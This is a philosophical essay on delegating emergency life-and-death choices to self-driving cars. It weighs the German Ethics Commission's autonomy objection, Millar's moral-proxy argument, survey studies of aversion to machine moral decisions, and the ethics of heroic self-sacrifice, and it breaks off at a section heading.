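# Should machines make life-and-death decisions in emergencies? Predictability, self-sacrifice and the power of the individual

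## What is handed over when a machine acts in an emergency

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. The software is there mainly to prevent crashes, and hardly any of what it does raises a moral question. But some crashes are unavoidable. Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a situation in which a vehicle will hit something whatever it does next. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives the everyday example of a car stopped at a traffic signal and hemmed in by other cars, which could not avoid a distracted truck driver coming up from behind even if it had perfect sensors.

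The car at the signal has almost nowhere to go. In other emergencies, a driver can still affect who gets hurt, and has traditionally been the one to choose, for example, whether to steer into a wall to miss a cyclist. A dilemma situation is an emergency in which every available action is likely to harm someone. Delegation means letting a machine carry out the choice that a person would otherwise have made in the moment. Critics say that delegation takes away a decision that belonged to people. Defenders answer that a rule fixed in advance is safer than a frightened person. Both speak of "the decision", but several people can contribute to it at different times, so it helps to identify who does what before taking a side.

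### The hillside

*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, describes a car travelling along a hillside road with several children playing ahead. A driver in control of the car could go over the cliff and die, or carry on towards the children and risk killing them. In a highly automated car, the programmer or a self-learning machine would have to decide instead.

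In its example, the Commission did not specify the speed, the stopping distance or the number of children, and did not mention the brakes. The two options are also not quite symmetrical, because a driver who goes over the cliff takes his own life, while one who stays on the road puts the children's lives at risk.

The Federal Minister of Transport and Digital Infrastructure appointed the Commission to draw up ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving. It first met on 30 September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a law professor at Bonn and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, and its report of June 2017 contains twenty ethical rules. The other thirteen members included professors of law, business ethics and technology assessment, a member of Daimler's board, Volkswagen's head of research and development, the president of the German Automobile Club, the chairman of the federation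 of consumer organisations, a retired federal prosecutor and an auxiliary bishop of Augsburg. Eric Hilgendorf, who holds a chair of criminal law at Würzburg, led the working group on unavoidable harm. The hillside case troubled the members because someone else would have decided whether the driver lived, which would make him "heteronomous", the opposite of autonomous.

### From trams to cars

Philosophers call cases of this kind the trolley problem. In 1967 Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he takes will die. Most people say they would send the tram towards the one man. Yet most of them balk at pushing a bystander off a bridge to stop the tram, which also kills one to save five. The puzzle is why people judge the two cases differently, and Judith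 Jarvis Thomson gave it its name in 1976. The German legal scholar Hans Welzel had discussed a similar case in 1951, and the Commission cited him when it compared dilemma situations on the road to the trolley problem. Such cases became relevant to cars when engineers began to design vehicles that could predict the results of several paths and take the least harmful. Goodall, who knew of no earlier published research on how a highly automated car should crash, adapted an example by Gary Marcus. A car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can leave the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving nobody else. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both. Or it can try to squeeze past, which works only if the bus driver corrects his course and otherwise causes a severe collision.

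The man who chooses on the hillside is one of the people who may die, unlike Foot's tram driver, who is in no danger. This is how self-sacrifice comes into the debate about cars.

### How much of the driving the machine does

Whether a driver hands anything over depends on the car's level of automation, which SAE International, a standards body, ranks from 0 (none) to 5. Level 1, driver assistance, helps with either steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does when it keeps a distance from the car in front. Level 2, partial automation, does both together, but the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to step in immediately. By July 2026, 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 automation, according to a ministry official quoted in Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*. On the hillside, a driver using Level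 2 is still driving and can turn the wheel. At Level 3, he may take his eyes off the road in some conditions but must take over when the car prompts him.

Driverless operation begins at Level 4. The software does all the driving within set limits (certain streets, speeds and weather) and brings the car to a safe stop if it cannot continue, without help from anyone on board. Level 5 would remove the limits. The Commission had mainly these two levels in mind, and wrote while companies were still developing and testing driverless taxis.

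Level 5 still does not exist anywhere, according to Antena 3's *„Uite, fără mâini pe volan”. Uber lansează taxiurile fără șofer în Europa* (autumn 2026). Level 4 does, nearly always as a taxi service. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, operates in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), and gives more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. Its cars stay within a set area in each city. In Los Angeles they covered about 210 square miles before Waymo added three neighbourhoods in November 2026, and they still could not serve the international airport. That same month, Waymo announced that it was taking its cars off all American freeways after several traffic incidents, according to FOX 13's *Waymo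 expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*.

The largest operator in China is the internet company Baidu, whose Apollo Go service carries passengers without a driver in Shenzhen and Dubai. Baidu (2026) put the service's "footprint" at 30 cities, which may include places where it is only testing, such as London and Hong Kong.

Europe is further behind. The Croatian company Verne has run a robotaxi service in Zagreb since April 2026 with Uber and the Chinese software firm Pony.ai, at first always with a safety operator behind the wheel. Antena 3 reported that rides without an operator in that seat began on 10 September, for invited passengers on a single 22-kilometre route to the airport. Verne regards these as tests and hopes to open them to the public in 2027, according to Newsbeat's *«Στο αεροδρόμιο, παρακαλώ»*. London's new robotaxi service still carries a safety driver.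 Growth is also legally limited, because EU-wide approval covers at most 1,500 such cars a year, according to Popa (2026) in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*.

Most people who ride in driverless cars today are passengers in somebody else's vehicle, which affects what they and the owner can each choose.

### Three times at which someone can choose

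Nobody is steering the driverless car on the hillside when the children come into view, but people have already chosen how it should respond.

Engineers make the choice when they write the software. Goodall pointed out that a human driver can decide how to crash as it happens, whereas an automated car follows logic that a programmer wrote months or years before. In the hillside case, the decision therefore lies with a team in an office, overseen by managers and lawyers and perhaps, above them, a legislator. The team might write a rule that the car must never leave the carriageway, or that it must minimise deaths, whoever dies. Either would be an ethics setting, a rule in the software that determines how the car distributes harm that it cannot avoid. The team might also write no such rule and leave the car to brake as hard as it can. Each option affects the passenger and the children, but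 the engineers know nothing about them, have not seen the road, and cannot ask the passenger whether he would rather go over the edge. The Commission granted that a programmer might well reach the ethically correct answer, but he would have to reach it in general terms, for a situation that he never sees.

An owner could also choose, if the manufacturer offered a setting. On the day she collects the car, she might set it to spare other people even if that kills her. On the hillside, the car would then go over the cliff because she had asked it to, possibly years earlier and with no particular children in mind. She could choose only among the options the engineers had provided. The setting would also apply to anyone inside, so if she had lent the car to her brother, he would die because of her choice. In a robotaxi the owner is a company, and the passenger could choose only if the company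 allowed it.

In the seconds before impact, the driver of a conventional car, or one with driver assistance or partial automation, chooses what to do. Only he sees these children on this road, and only he can choose to sacrifice his own life. In a Level 3 car, he may be reading when the children appear, and the Commission wanted the car to keep control in an emergency if there was no time to hand it back. In a driverless car, no human chooses at this point. The car's response depends on what people decided earlier and what its sensors detect now. An override, meaning a person's ability to take control back from the machine, would let a human choose in these seconds if there were enough time to use it.

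Strictly speaking, then, the driver hands over only the last of these choices, and the car takes on only part of it. The engineers, and possibly an owner, make the other part in advance, without knowing the circumstances. The engineers also choose for every car that runs the software, whereas the driver chose for one.

### What the software does in those seconds

The example has the car detect "several children", as if that were simply given. In practice the software works from estimates. It has to infer from sensor data what is on the road, predict where each thing will move, and work out what would probably follow from each path open to the car. Goodall wrote down a primitive version of the last step. For each path X, the software takes every possible outcome x, multiplies its severity s(x) by its estimated probability P(x|X), and adds up the results:

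f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x|X)

The car takes the path with the lowest total. Suppose that on the hillside there are one passenger and three children, each death scores 1, and nothing else counts. If going over the cliff would kill the passenger with a probability of 0.9, that path scores 0.9. If the software estimates each child's risk of death at 0.2 when the car brakes and stays on the road, staying scores 0.6 and the car stays. If it estimates the risk at 0.4, staying scores 1.2 and the car goes over the cliff. The values and the code are the same in both cases, and only the estimate differs, perhaps because one child was half hidden by a bend.

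Now suppose the engineers count the passenger's death double. The cliff option then scores 1.8, and the car stays on the road at either estimate. Goodall thought that estimating the probabilities was the hardest part technically and that scoring severity was the hardest part morally, since somebody has to put comparable numbers on death, injury and property damage. On the technical part, the Commission admitted in 2017 that no system yet had all the information needed to forecast an accident's consequences as reliably as textbook cases assume.

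Other systems learn how to behave and don't calculate an explicit sum of this kind. Tesla uses video of human drivers to train an "end-to-end" neural network, which turns sensor input more or less directly into driving, and Baidu trains its robotaxi software in a simulated world, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Engineers who work like this choose the examples and the measure of success, and training adjusts the network to fit. They don't have to write any rule about children and cliffs. Ordinary driving footage can contain few scenes like the hillside, so they may not know what the car would do there until they test it. People still make the choice when they build the software, but they may not notice that they are making it.

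That would change if the car went on learning after it left the factory. The Commission distinguished learning systems, which developers train in advance, from self-learning systems, which also change while in use. Two self-learning cars of the same model could come to behave differently on the same hillside, and neither would behave quite as it had when the engineers tested it. The Commission's members wanted to keep self-learning systems out of safety-critical functions until it was certain enough that the systems could judge situations correctly.

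Neither a formula nor a trained network deliberates as a person does. A driver might think of his children, doubt his first impulse, and act against his own interest for a reason he accepts as his. The kinds of software described here apply their weights, or respond as they were trained to, without questioning whether the weights are right or caring what happens to the passenger. A driver with two seconds left may not deliberate either, in which case the comparison is between a machine and what a person could do with more time.

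## The argument that delegation disempowers the individual

Suppose the software on the hillside always does what a wise and well-informed driver would have done. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving still objected to leaving the decision to it. Even if the programmer's choice were correct and most of society agreed with it, it would remain an "external decision", because the person who may die did not make it. The Commission warned that this would make people heteronomous, or governed by others, in matters of life and death.

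A programmer also has to decide without seeing the road or the children. Better sensors and software might one day make up for that, but someone outside the car would still be making the decision.

The Commission also worried that if the law prescribed how every car must behave on the hillside, the government would be imposing its own idea of right conduct, which the Commission called paternalistic. Paternalism usually means overruling a competent adult for his own good. In the Commission's example, a care robot may lay out a patient's medicine but must not force her to swallow it. The term "paternalism" fits an ethics setting that always protects the passenger, even one who would rather die than hit a child. "Coercion" would be more accurate for a setting that takes him over the cliff, because it overrules him for the children's good.

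### The argument in steps

The Commission made its case in about a page. In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. A competent adult has a right to govern his own life, which means acting on reasons that he accepts as his own, as long as he respects the rights of others.
2. Few choices fall more clearly under that right than whether to give up his life.
3. In some emergencies, a driver can save other people by risking his life, and nobody is entitled to demand that he does. He may do it or not, so the choice is his.
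4. In a driverless car, the engineers who write the software, or the legislators who instruct them, make that choice beforehand without asking him.
5. Their decision does not become his because it is correct, or even because he would have decided the same way.
6. Delegation therefore takes away a decision that was his to make. This is disempowerment, and it wrongs him even if the car does as well as he would have done.

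The Commission explicitly supported the premise about sacrifice by refusing to impose on drivers any duty to die for others, even where that is the only way to save those others. In *Operationalising the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues (2022) warned that technology that bypasses people's judgement leaves designers and engineers to decide about users' well-being, although they have neither the right nor any particular competence to do so. They were working from a 2020 report for the European Union, in which fourteen experts made personal autonomy one of eight principles for automated driving.

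The argument depends mainly on the claim that a correct decision can still be somebody else's. The claim is plausible in other parts of life. A woman whose parents choose her husband without consulting her has a grievance, even if she would have picked the same man.

Even if delegation disempowers people, there can be good enough reasons to take a decision away from them. The Commission itself thought that society might have a moral duty to introduce automated driving if it prevented enough harm. But if the argument is right, the driver's loss of the decision must be considered alongside the safety figures.

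### Kant and self-government

The Commission based its objection on Kantian ethics, in which moral self-determination is the foundation of a life guided by reason. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant called a will autonomous when it acts on a principle that it gives itself and could accept as a law for everyone. A will is heteronomous when its principle comes from somewhere else, such as an order, a hope of reward or a strong desire. On this account, a shopkeeper who charges honest prices only because it is good for business does the right thing without governing himself, because he takes his principle from his interests.

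Kant's essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) is even closer to the case of the car. Kant mocked people who find it convenient to let others think for them, relying on a book for their understanding, a doctor for decisions about their diet and a pastor for their conscience.

But Kant can also help the other side. What he meant by autonomy is closer to following a rule that one adopts after calm reflection, and would want everyone to follow, than to doing whatever one feels like. A driver who swerves in panic is not acting on any principle, so he is hardly autonomous in Kant's sense. The Commission was defending a more modern and permissive idea, that people have a right to run their own lives, even badly. It even counted an aggressive driving style among the "objectively unreasonable" decisions that autonomous people can make.

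### The heart device and the tunnel

The Canadian philosopher Jason Millar had reached a similar conclusion through an analogy with medicine. In *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015), he rejected the common view that tools are morally neutral and that only their designers and users deserve moral scrutiny. A moral proxy is a person or device that carries out a moral choice on someone else's behalf. In a hospital, the proxy is often a relative of a patient who cannot speak for herself. Courts in Canada and the United States expect the relative to choose what the patient would choose if she could judge soundly, so an ideal proxy only passes on her decision. Relatives find this difficult, and Millar cited a Canadian case in which parents refused routine surgery for their severely disabled seven-year-old son because they thought it would only prolong his suffering. The Supreme Court of British Columbia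 disagreed with them about what was best for the boy.

Millar argued that a device can be a proxy too. His example is Jane, a fictional patient based on first-person accounts. She has an implanted defibrillator, which shocks her heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. After three uneventful years, it goes off while she is in a meeting. She receives seven series of shocks, and compares the first jolt to a horse kicking her in the chest. Her doctors tell her that the device performed perfectly and saved her life.

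The device's setting determines in practice whether Jane continues to be revived, which is a moral question. The device will try to resuscitate her every time unless it is turned off, in which case she may die. If she no longer wants to be revived and cannot turn it off, it is carrying out somebody else's choice about her death. Millar concluded that the device must have an off switch, and that designers should avoid making the setting hard for the patient to change. His argument requires only that engineers would design a defibrillator better if they treated it as a proxy, not that it has a mind.

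Doctors once routinely made such choices for their patients, and sometimes lied to them for their own good. Medicine has since moved to informed consent. The patient must understand what she is agreeing to, agree freely, have a reasonably full set of options, and be able to change her mind at any time. Millar feared that engineers would accidentally bring paternalism back.

He then applied the idea to a self-driving car. Steve is travelling in one along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car cannot stop in time, and can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. If the manufacturer's engineers have programmed it to carry straight on, it acts as the manufacturer's proxy, although Steve may believe that he ought to risk his life for a child. Millar thought that leaving Steve out of the decision was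 paternalistic even if the programming happened to match his wishes, because Steve's life was directly at risk and the manufacturer's was not. In an article for Quartz, he called the tunnel case "effectively an end-of-life decision" for the driver, and compared it with a cancer patient's decision about chemotherapy, which doctors leave to the patient. He proposed letting users choose the setting, which has its own difficulties.

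With only a fraction of a second left, Steve can no more give instructions than an unconscious patient can. In this respect the medical comparison works better than it first appears to, even though Steve is awake and competent, unlike the patients who usually need a proxy. He can have a say only if someone has asked him earlier.

### Other people's lives

In another respect, the comparison is poor. Decisions about Jane's defibrillator or a patient's chemotherapy put only the patient's own life at stake, whereas in the tunnel a child will die if Steve chooses to save himself. Defenders of delegation can therefore reply that the decision was never the driver's alone, because his right to run his own life doesn't include deciding whether a stranger lives. The child also gains no say when a driver makes the choice instead of an engineer. If being heteronomous means living or dying by another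 person's decision, she is heteronomous either way, as are pedestrians in general.

A critic of delegation does best to concede that it does not always disempower the individual. If a car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two pedestrians, with no danger to the driver, he has no special authority over which of them dies, so he loses nothing that was his when software chooses. The critic can still defend the driver's authority over his own sacrifice, since nobody else can generously give his life on his behalf.

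Even that authority has unclear limits. The Commission held that drivers have no duty to sacrifice themselves, but also that the people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who have no part in it. It did not explain how a driver on the hillside could stay on the road without violating the second principle. If the children count as uninvolved, his only permissible option may be to steer over the edge, which nobody can demand of him. And if his daughter is in the back seat, he would be making that choice for her as well.

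### Bus and taxi passengers

A second reply is that millions of people give up this decision every day. A bus passenger has no say in whether the driver swerves, and nobody thinks she has lost her autonomy by buying a ticket. To show that scepticism about new machines is normal, the Commission used the example of electronic lifts, which frightened people at first and are now among the safest and most heavily used forms of mass transport. The example also supports this reply, because lift passengers trust a machine with their lives without feeling any less free.

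The critic can answer that the bus passenger has entrusted herself to a person. The bus driver sees the road, shares the danger and can be moved by the same reasons that would move her. Afterwards, a court can ask him why he acted as he did. An engineer who wrote a rule two years ago was not there and was never at risk. These real differences may be good reasons to prefer a human driver, but they concern who is better suited to decide. The passenger decides nothing in either vehicle, so replacing a bus or taxi driver with software takes power from the driver and not from her.

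A better answer is that the bus passenger can still choose to drive tomorrow. She would lose that freedom if the law required automated driving, if manufacturers stopped selling cars with steering wheels, or if she forgot how to drive. The Commission thought that freedom of action includes the freedom not to use a technology, and that a general gain in safety could not by itself justify making automated driving compulsory. So the comparison with buses holds for people who would have been passengers anyway and for drivers who can still choose to drive, but it does not show that everyone else should have to travel as passengers.

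### Choosing a delegate

People also exercise their autonomy by choosing who will act for them. They appoint lawyers, give relatives power of attorney and let a surgeon make decisions while they are unconscious. On this view, someone who buys a driverless car exercises autonomy by deciding not to drive.

Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, helps explain why this reply is attractive. He distinguished two meanings of "autonomy" in driving. One is control over how the car drives, which favours designs that share control with a person. The other is the freedom to pursue a good life by getting around, which favours full automation. A blind woman who cannot drive gives up no control when she uses a driverless car, and she gains the freedom to visit friends or take a job across town without help. At least in her case, it would be strange to say that delegation is disempowering. A commuter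 gets back the hours he spent driving, and may have more choice about where to live. Fossa thought that the two kinds of autonomy require conflicting designs, and did not claim to have reconciled them.

The critic's best answer draws on informed consent. Hiring a delegate counts as self-government only if the person knows what he is handing over and could have decided otherwise. A buyer who accepts forty pages of terms, and never learns whether his car would leave the road to spare a child, has authorised the car to drive him to work, but it is much less clear that he has authorised it to kill him. A patient can withdraw consent up to the moment of treatment, whereas the buyer cannot change his mind in the last two seconds before a crash. Kant's joke about the pastor applies here too, because the people he mocked had chosen their advisers freely, out of what he considered laziness and cowardice.

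Both points concern how companies now obtain consent, not delegation itself. A manufacturer could meet most of the objection by explaining the ethics setting in plain language and selling the car to someone who has other ways to travel.

### Clear answers

Finally, a defender of delegation can point to cases where only one choice is acceptable. If a car can avoid a child by scraping a parked van, it should scrape the van. Every decent driver would do the same, and no driver has a right to hit the child to avoid damaging his car. Software that makes this choice every time therefore leaves him as free as he was before. The Commission's own rules require cars to accept damage to property or harm to animals if that would prevent injury to people. Kant offers some support, since he thought that free people would all give themselves the same moral law.

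One answer is that doing the right thing oneself has value apart from the result. This has some merit, but that value matters little when a child is in the road. Few people would accept even a slightly higher risk of hitting her so that a driver could have the experience of choosing well.

A more damaging objection is that few hard cases have clear answers. The Commission noticed that even its rule about property could go wrong, for instance if the damage caused an oil spill from a road tanker or cut off power to a whole city. It kept the rule because the rule was workable and would prevent the most harm in most cases. It was much more cautious about choices between one human life and another. It wrote that these decisions depend on the particular situation and on people's unpredictable behaviour, so nobody can program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver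 who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find that he was not to blame after considering the circumstances. The Commission did not think that programmers could turn such a judgement, made afterwards about one driver, into a general rule.

In the hillside case, there may be no single correct answer. If going over the cliff would be admirable but is not the driver's duty, he is morally free to go or not, and an engineer who programs the car to do either makes a choice that was the driver's to make.

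After these replies, the argument still applies to people who would otherwise have been driving, whose own lives are in danger, and who had no real chance to say what they wanted. Such people are rarer than participants in the debate suggest, and most passengers in today's robotaxis are not among them.

### Whether people object to machines deciding

A separate question is whether ordinary people feel they lose something when a machine decides. Bigman and Gray ran nine studies on this, reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). In the driving study, 242 people from the United States and Canada answered an online questionnaire. Some read that a human driver would make the life-and-death decisions in a new model of car, while others read that an autonomous computer program would. They then rated how acceptable this was, from 1 to 5. Further studies, each with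 about 240 people, covered other kinds of decision.

| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death decisions in driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Drone strike that misses its target and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |

In the surgery and drone studies, the human and the machine made the same decision with the same result, so participants were not simply guessing that the machine would do worse. Bigman and Gray had described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which may have prejudiced people against it, but the gap was still 1.12 when they repeated the drone study without that description. People were also averse to machines making these decisions when the decision turned out well. They objected less when the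 machine only advised a human. They also objected less when told about its expertise, but only if the researchers made its advantage very obvious.

These results support the argument from disempowerment less than they seem to. In the surgery study, the child's parents could not be reached, so either a doctor or a computer decided for him, and in the parole study either a committee or a computer decided for the prisoner. Participants still preferred human decision-makers, and the gap was largest in the parole study, where nobody lost control over his own life to the machine. Bigman and Gray traced much of the aversion to the belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. Participants in the parole study rated the committee's capacity for feeling at 3.70 out of 5 and the computer's at 1.20. People could object to machines on these grounds without caring who had the right to decide.

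*Rage against the machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could delegate a task that affected how much money a third party received. Participants were reluctant to delegate it to a machine, and observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person. Neither distrust of the machine nor doubts about its usefulness explained the pattern. People may still have a reason to delegate to a machine. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, reported that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated to a machine than if they had delegated to another person.

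More recent studies of moral advice only partly fit this picture. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies with 2,604 participants. People expected artificial advisers to favour whatever does the most good overall, even at an individual's expense, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned that way. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which used eighteen moral dilemmas, an AI's recommendation swayed people about as much as social pressure from other humans when it came with reasons, and less when it came without them. The researchers wanted the result replicated with a larger, more varied sample. People kept the final decision in both cases, so neither paper tests delegation directly.

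Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested delegation and found that people delegated more often to an AI than to a person, the opposite of Gogoll and Uhl's result. Their two experiments had 5,639 participants, who chose between a donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and one that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. In the conditions with real consequences, the researchers paid out one donation in ten. Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to another participant, and others could delegate it to an AI they knew nothing about. In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17 per cent of those offered the AI delegated, compared with 6.75 per cent of those offered a person. In the second, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8 per cent for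 the AI and 18.3 per cent for a person.

This may be partly because Bigman and Gray's participants judged other people's decisions, whereas these participants had a hard choice of their own to get rid of. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Gogoll and Uhl's participants also had something real to delegate. Hüholt and Szech found signs that people wanted to be free of the responsibility. Those who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI. People who had the AI available also rated its moral abilities more highly when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 against 2.63 out of 5), perhaps because they were looking for a reason to let it decide. But the difference is small, and in the first experiment, expecting the AI to decide better was a more common stated reason for choosing it than wanting to pass on responsibility.

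Most people who could have used the AI made the choice themselves, 83 per cent in the first experiment and 72 per cent in the second. But they were deciding what would happen to children they would never meet, and none had to decide whether to risk their own life.

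## What admiration for self-sacrifice shows

Opponents of delegation often appeal to people's admiration for those who give their lives for others. A typical example appears in the comments under The New Neo's *Programming the morals of the self-driving car*, a blog post about a car that must either hit ten people or swerve into a wall and probably kill its only occupant. The blogger thought the individual should decide. One commenter agreed, although he thought he knew the right answer. He wrote that people admire a pilot who steers his falling aircraft away from houses simply because the pilot did the right thing despite the harm to himself. But he thought it would still be wrong to take the decision away, because that "disempowers the individual". He later added that an algorithm following the same principle would be morally correct if it did not deprive the driver of his autonomy.

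Step by step, the argument is:

1. People admire a pilot who gives his life to keep a falling aircraft away from houses.
2. They admire him because what he did was right.
3. It is therefore right for a driver to give his life if he would otherwise kill innocent people.
4. Software that sent the car into the wall would also do the right thing, considered apart from who decides.
5. But it would take the decision from the driver, which wrongs him.
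6. So the driver should decide, and not the software.

Unlike most critics of machines, the commenter accepts that the software would get the answer right, so a lot depends on what "right" means. If the driver has a duty to hit the wall, he has little claim to make the decision himself, just as he has no claim to decide whether to hit a child or scrape a parked van. He has a much stronger claim if hitting the wall would be good but optional, but then it is no longer obvious that software would be right to do it for him.

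### Beyond the call of duty

A supererogatory act is a good act that goes beyond what duty requires. The word comes from the Latin for paying out more than is due, as David Heyd explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002). Catholic theologians developed the idea, and Luther and Calvin attacked it because they thought nobody could do even as much as God required. The modern debate began with J. O. Urmson's article "Saints and Heroes" in 1958. Philosophers had usually classed acts as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Urmson pointed out that none of these classes fits the act of a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save others. His act is far better than a merely permitted one, but nobody could have blamed him for staying where he was. Urmson therefore added a class of acts that are good to do but not bad to leave undone.

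The Seven Pillars Institute describes a man who survived an air crash and, in the water, passed his life-lines to other people. We admire him without condemning the survivors who kept theirs. Heroes themselves often say that they only did what they had to. Archer's *Heroic Supererogation* treats such testimony as one source of the puzzles heroism raises for moral philosophy. Heyd suspects that many of them are being modest and would not say that everyone else in their position had the same duty.

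Some philosophers deny that there are any supererogatory acts. They argue that the reasons for the best available act outweigh the reasons against it, so it must be wrong not to do it. Elizabeth Pybus took this side in *Saints and Heroes*, a reply to Urmson's paper of the same name. Heyd answers that "ought" can recommend an act without imposing a duty, as in "you ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition." Urmson later regretted bringing the term "supererogatory" into moral philosophy because it grouped heroism with small acts of consideration, but he still thought that heroic acts were not duties.

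A bigger problem for the commenter is that his pilot differs from Urmson's soldier. The soldier protects his comrades from somebody else's grenade, whereas the pilot's own aircraft is about to kill the people in the houses. Most people think the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to rescue. A professional pilot may also have special duties, like the firefighters Heyd discusses, who can reasonably say that running into a burning house is their job. A driver is in a similar position, because his own car endangers the children. One commenter in MetaFilter's *BEEP! BEEP! MURDER!* (2015) even said that a self-driving car should always kill the driver first, because the person outside never agreed to let an algorithm decide whether they live.

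How much a driver owes presumably depends on how the emergency arose. If he took the bend too fast, it is hard for him to argue that the children should die instead of him. If a tyre burst, he has done nothing wrong, and dying to save them looks much more like heroism. The passenger in a driverless car does not even steer. The car is on the road because of his journey, but he is still closer to a bystander than the driver is, so the idea of supererogation, or doing more than duty requires, fits him best.

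### A pilot who would have died anyway

The blogger objected that a pilot whose aircraft is going down anyway does not hurt himself by steering it away from houses. She suggested that the commenter might mean a pilot flying alone who could parachute to safety but stays at the controls.

Philosophers' definitions support her. *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (Overvold, 1980) defines self-sacrifice as knowingly and voluntarily passing up an alternative that would have been better for oneself, and notes that people usually reserve the word for great losses. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood, 2011) requires that the act be voluntary, informed and worse for the person than something else he could have done. The doomed pilot acts knowingly and voluntarily, but he has no better alternative to give up. The pilot with the parachute does, and his act can be a sacrifice even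 if he might survive. If he has a 90 per cent chance of surviving by ejecting at once, and only a 40 per cent chance if he first clears the houses, he gives up more than half his chance of living by staying.

The commenter replied that he was not sure every doomed pilot would turn away from the houses, and that people would not be so approving if it were a given. He has a point, since it takes self-command to think about strangers in the last seconds of one's life. Heathwood similarly allows that someone who gives to charity, and would have been miserable with guilt if she hadn't, can deserve praise for her generosity even though she sacrifices nothing overall. Even so, we can learn little from the doomed pilot about a driver who would otherwise live. If a car's passenger will die whichever way it steers, a rule that turns it away from a cyclist deprives the passenger only of the decision.

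Another commenter described a friend who died at an airshow while landing a P-51, a Second World War fighter. The friend found himself above and behind a younger pilot, pulled up to avoid landing on him, stalled and crashed. The commenter believed that his friend had known the danger and accepted it to save the other man. The friend had very little time, which makes his case closer to a driver's emergency than the parachute case is, but also harder to interpret. He may not have had a safer option, since a collision might have killed him too, and he may have pulled up by reflex. Whether people choose at all in so little time is an empirical question.

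### Whether the admirable act is the right one

Even if the pilot had a parachute and chose to stay, people's admiration for him may be a poor guide to whether he did the right thing, because it seems to depend more on the choice than on the result. *Can you win the medal of honor for jumping on a mango* (2010) discusses Ballard, an American serviceman who threw himself on a grenade in the Vietnam War. The grenade was a dud and left him unhurt, but the usual intuition is that he deserved the Medal of Honor as much as the men who died smothering live ones. He would have been just as brave if he had jumped on a bar of soap carved to look like a grenade, or on a piece of fruit he had mistaken for one, and the post raises the question of whether he would have deserved the medal in those cases too.

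We can also admire someone's courage and think he made a mistake. Smilansky (2021), in *A Puzzle about Self-Sacrificing Altruism*, gives the example of running into a burning house to save a hamster. More surprisingly, he argues that someone who dies to save one ordinary stranger may also be making a mistake. Her sacrifice makes her morally exceptional, so the world loses a hero and keeps an ordinary person. Smilansky admits this implies something that at first sounds absurd, that a woman who has risked her life to save one drowning child should perhaps let the next one drown, because she is now too valuable to lose.

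It is hard to believe that a rescuer's courage counts against the rescue. But even if Smilansky is right that it does, his argument does not help critics of self-driving cars. He assumes that most of the hero's extra worth comes from the act of self-sacrifice, and a passenger performs no such act when software drives the car into a wall. On his view, then, the world loses less when a machine imposes the death than when a person chooses it.

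Admirers may also have motives of their own. Dessalles (2024), in *Why honor heroes?*, used a computer simulation to argue that people praise heroes partly to advertise their own commitment to the hero's values, and that heroism can emerge because it brings praise. This would explain why admiration is so common without assuming that it is accurate. It is a reason not to treat widespread approval as proof that an act is good, though people can also have selfish reasons for praising things that really are good.

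### Sacrifice by software

If the car drives its passenger into the wall without asking him, other people have sacrificed him. He has not sacrificed himself by Heathwood's definition, because although he suffers a great loss, he did not choose it and may not have known that it could happen. Heyd wrote that forcing someone to perform a supererogatory act would be absurd, however good the consequences, because part of the act's value comes from its being optional.

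The engineers who wrote the rule have not sacrificed themselves either, since they give up nothing. Heyd doubts that a government can perform supererogatory acts, because it is an impersonal institution that cannot feel altruism or sacrifice itself for anyone. The same seems true of a car manufacturer. Heyd also holds that a supererogatory act requires an altruistic intention, which the software presumably lacks. In *Supererogation and The Intentions of The Agent*, Archer examined whether this requirement is justified, but the answer makes little difference here because the passenger made no choice either way.

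The pilot's act was noble partly because the pilot chose it. The commenter treated the imposed crash as the same noble act with one drawback, the loss of autonomy. But without the choice, only the outcome remains, with ten people alive and one dead. That may be a good enough reason to write the rule, but the rule's defenders have to argue from the outcome and cannot appeal to the pilot's heroism.

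### The same admiration, used for delegation

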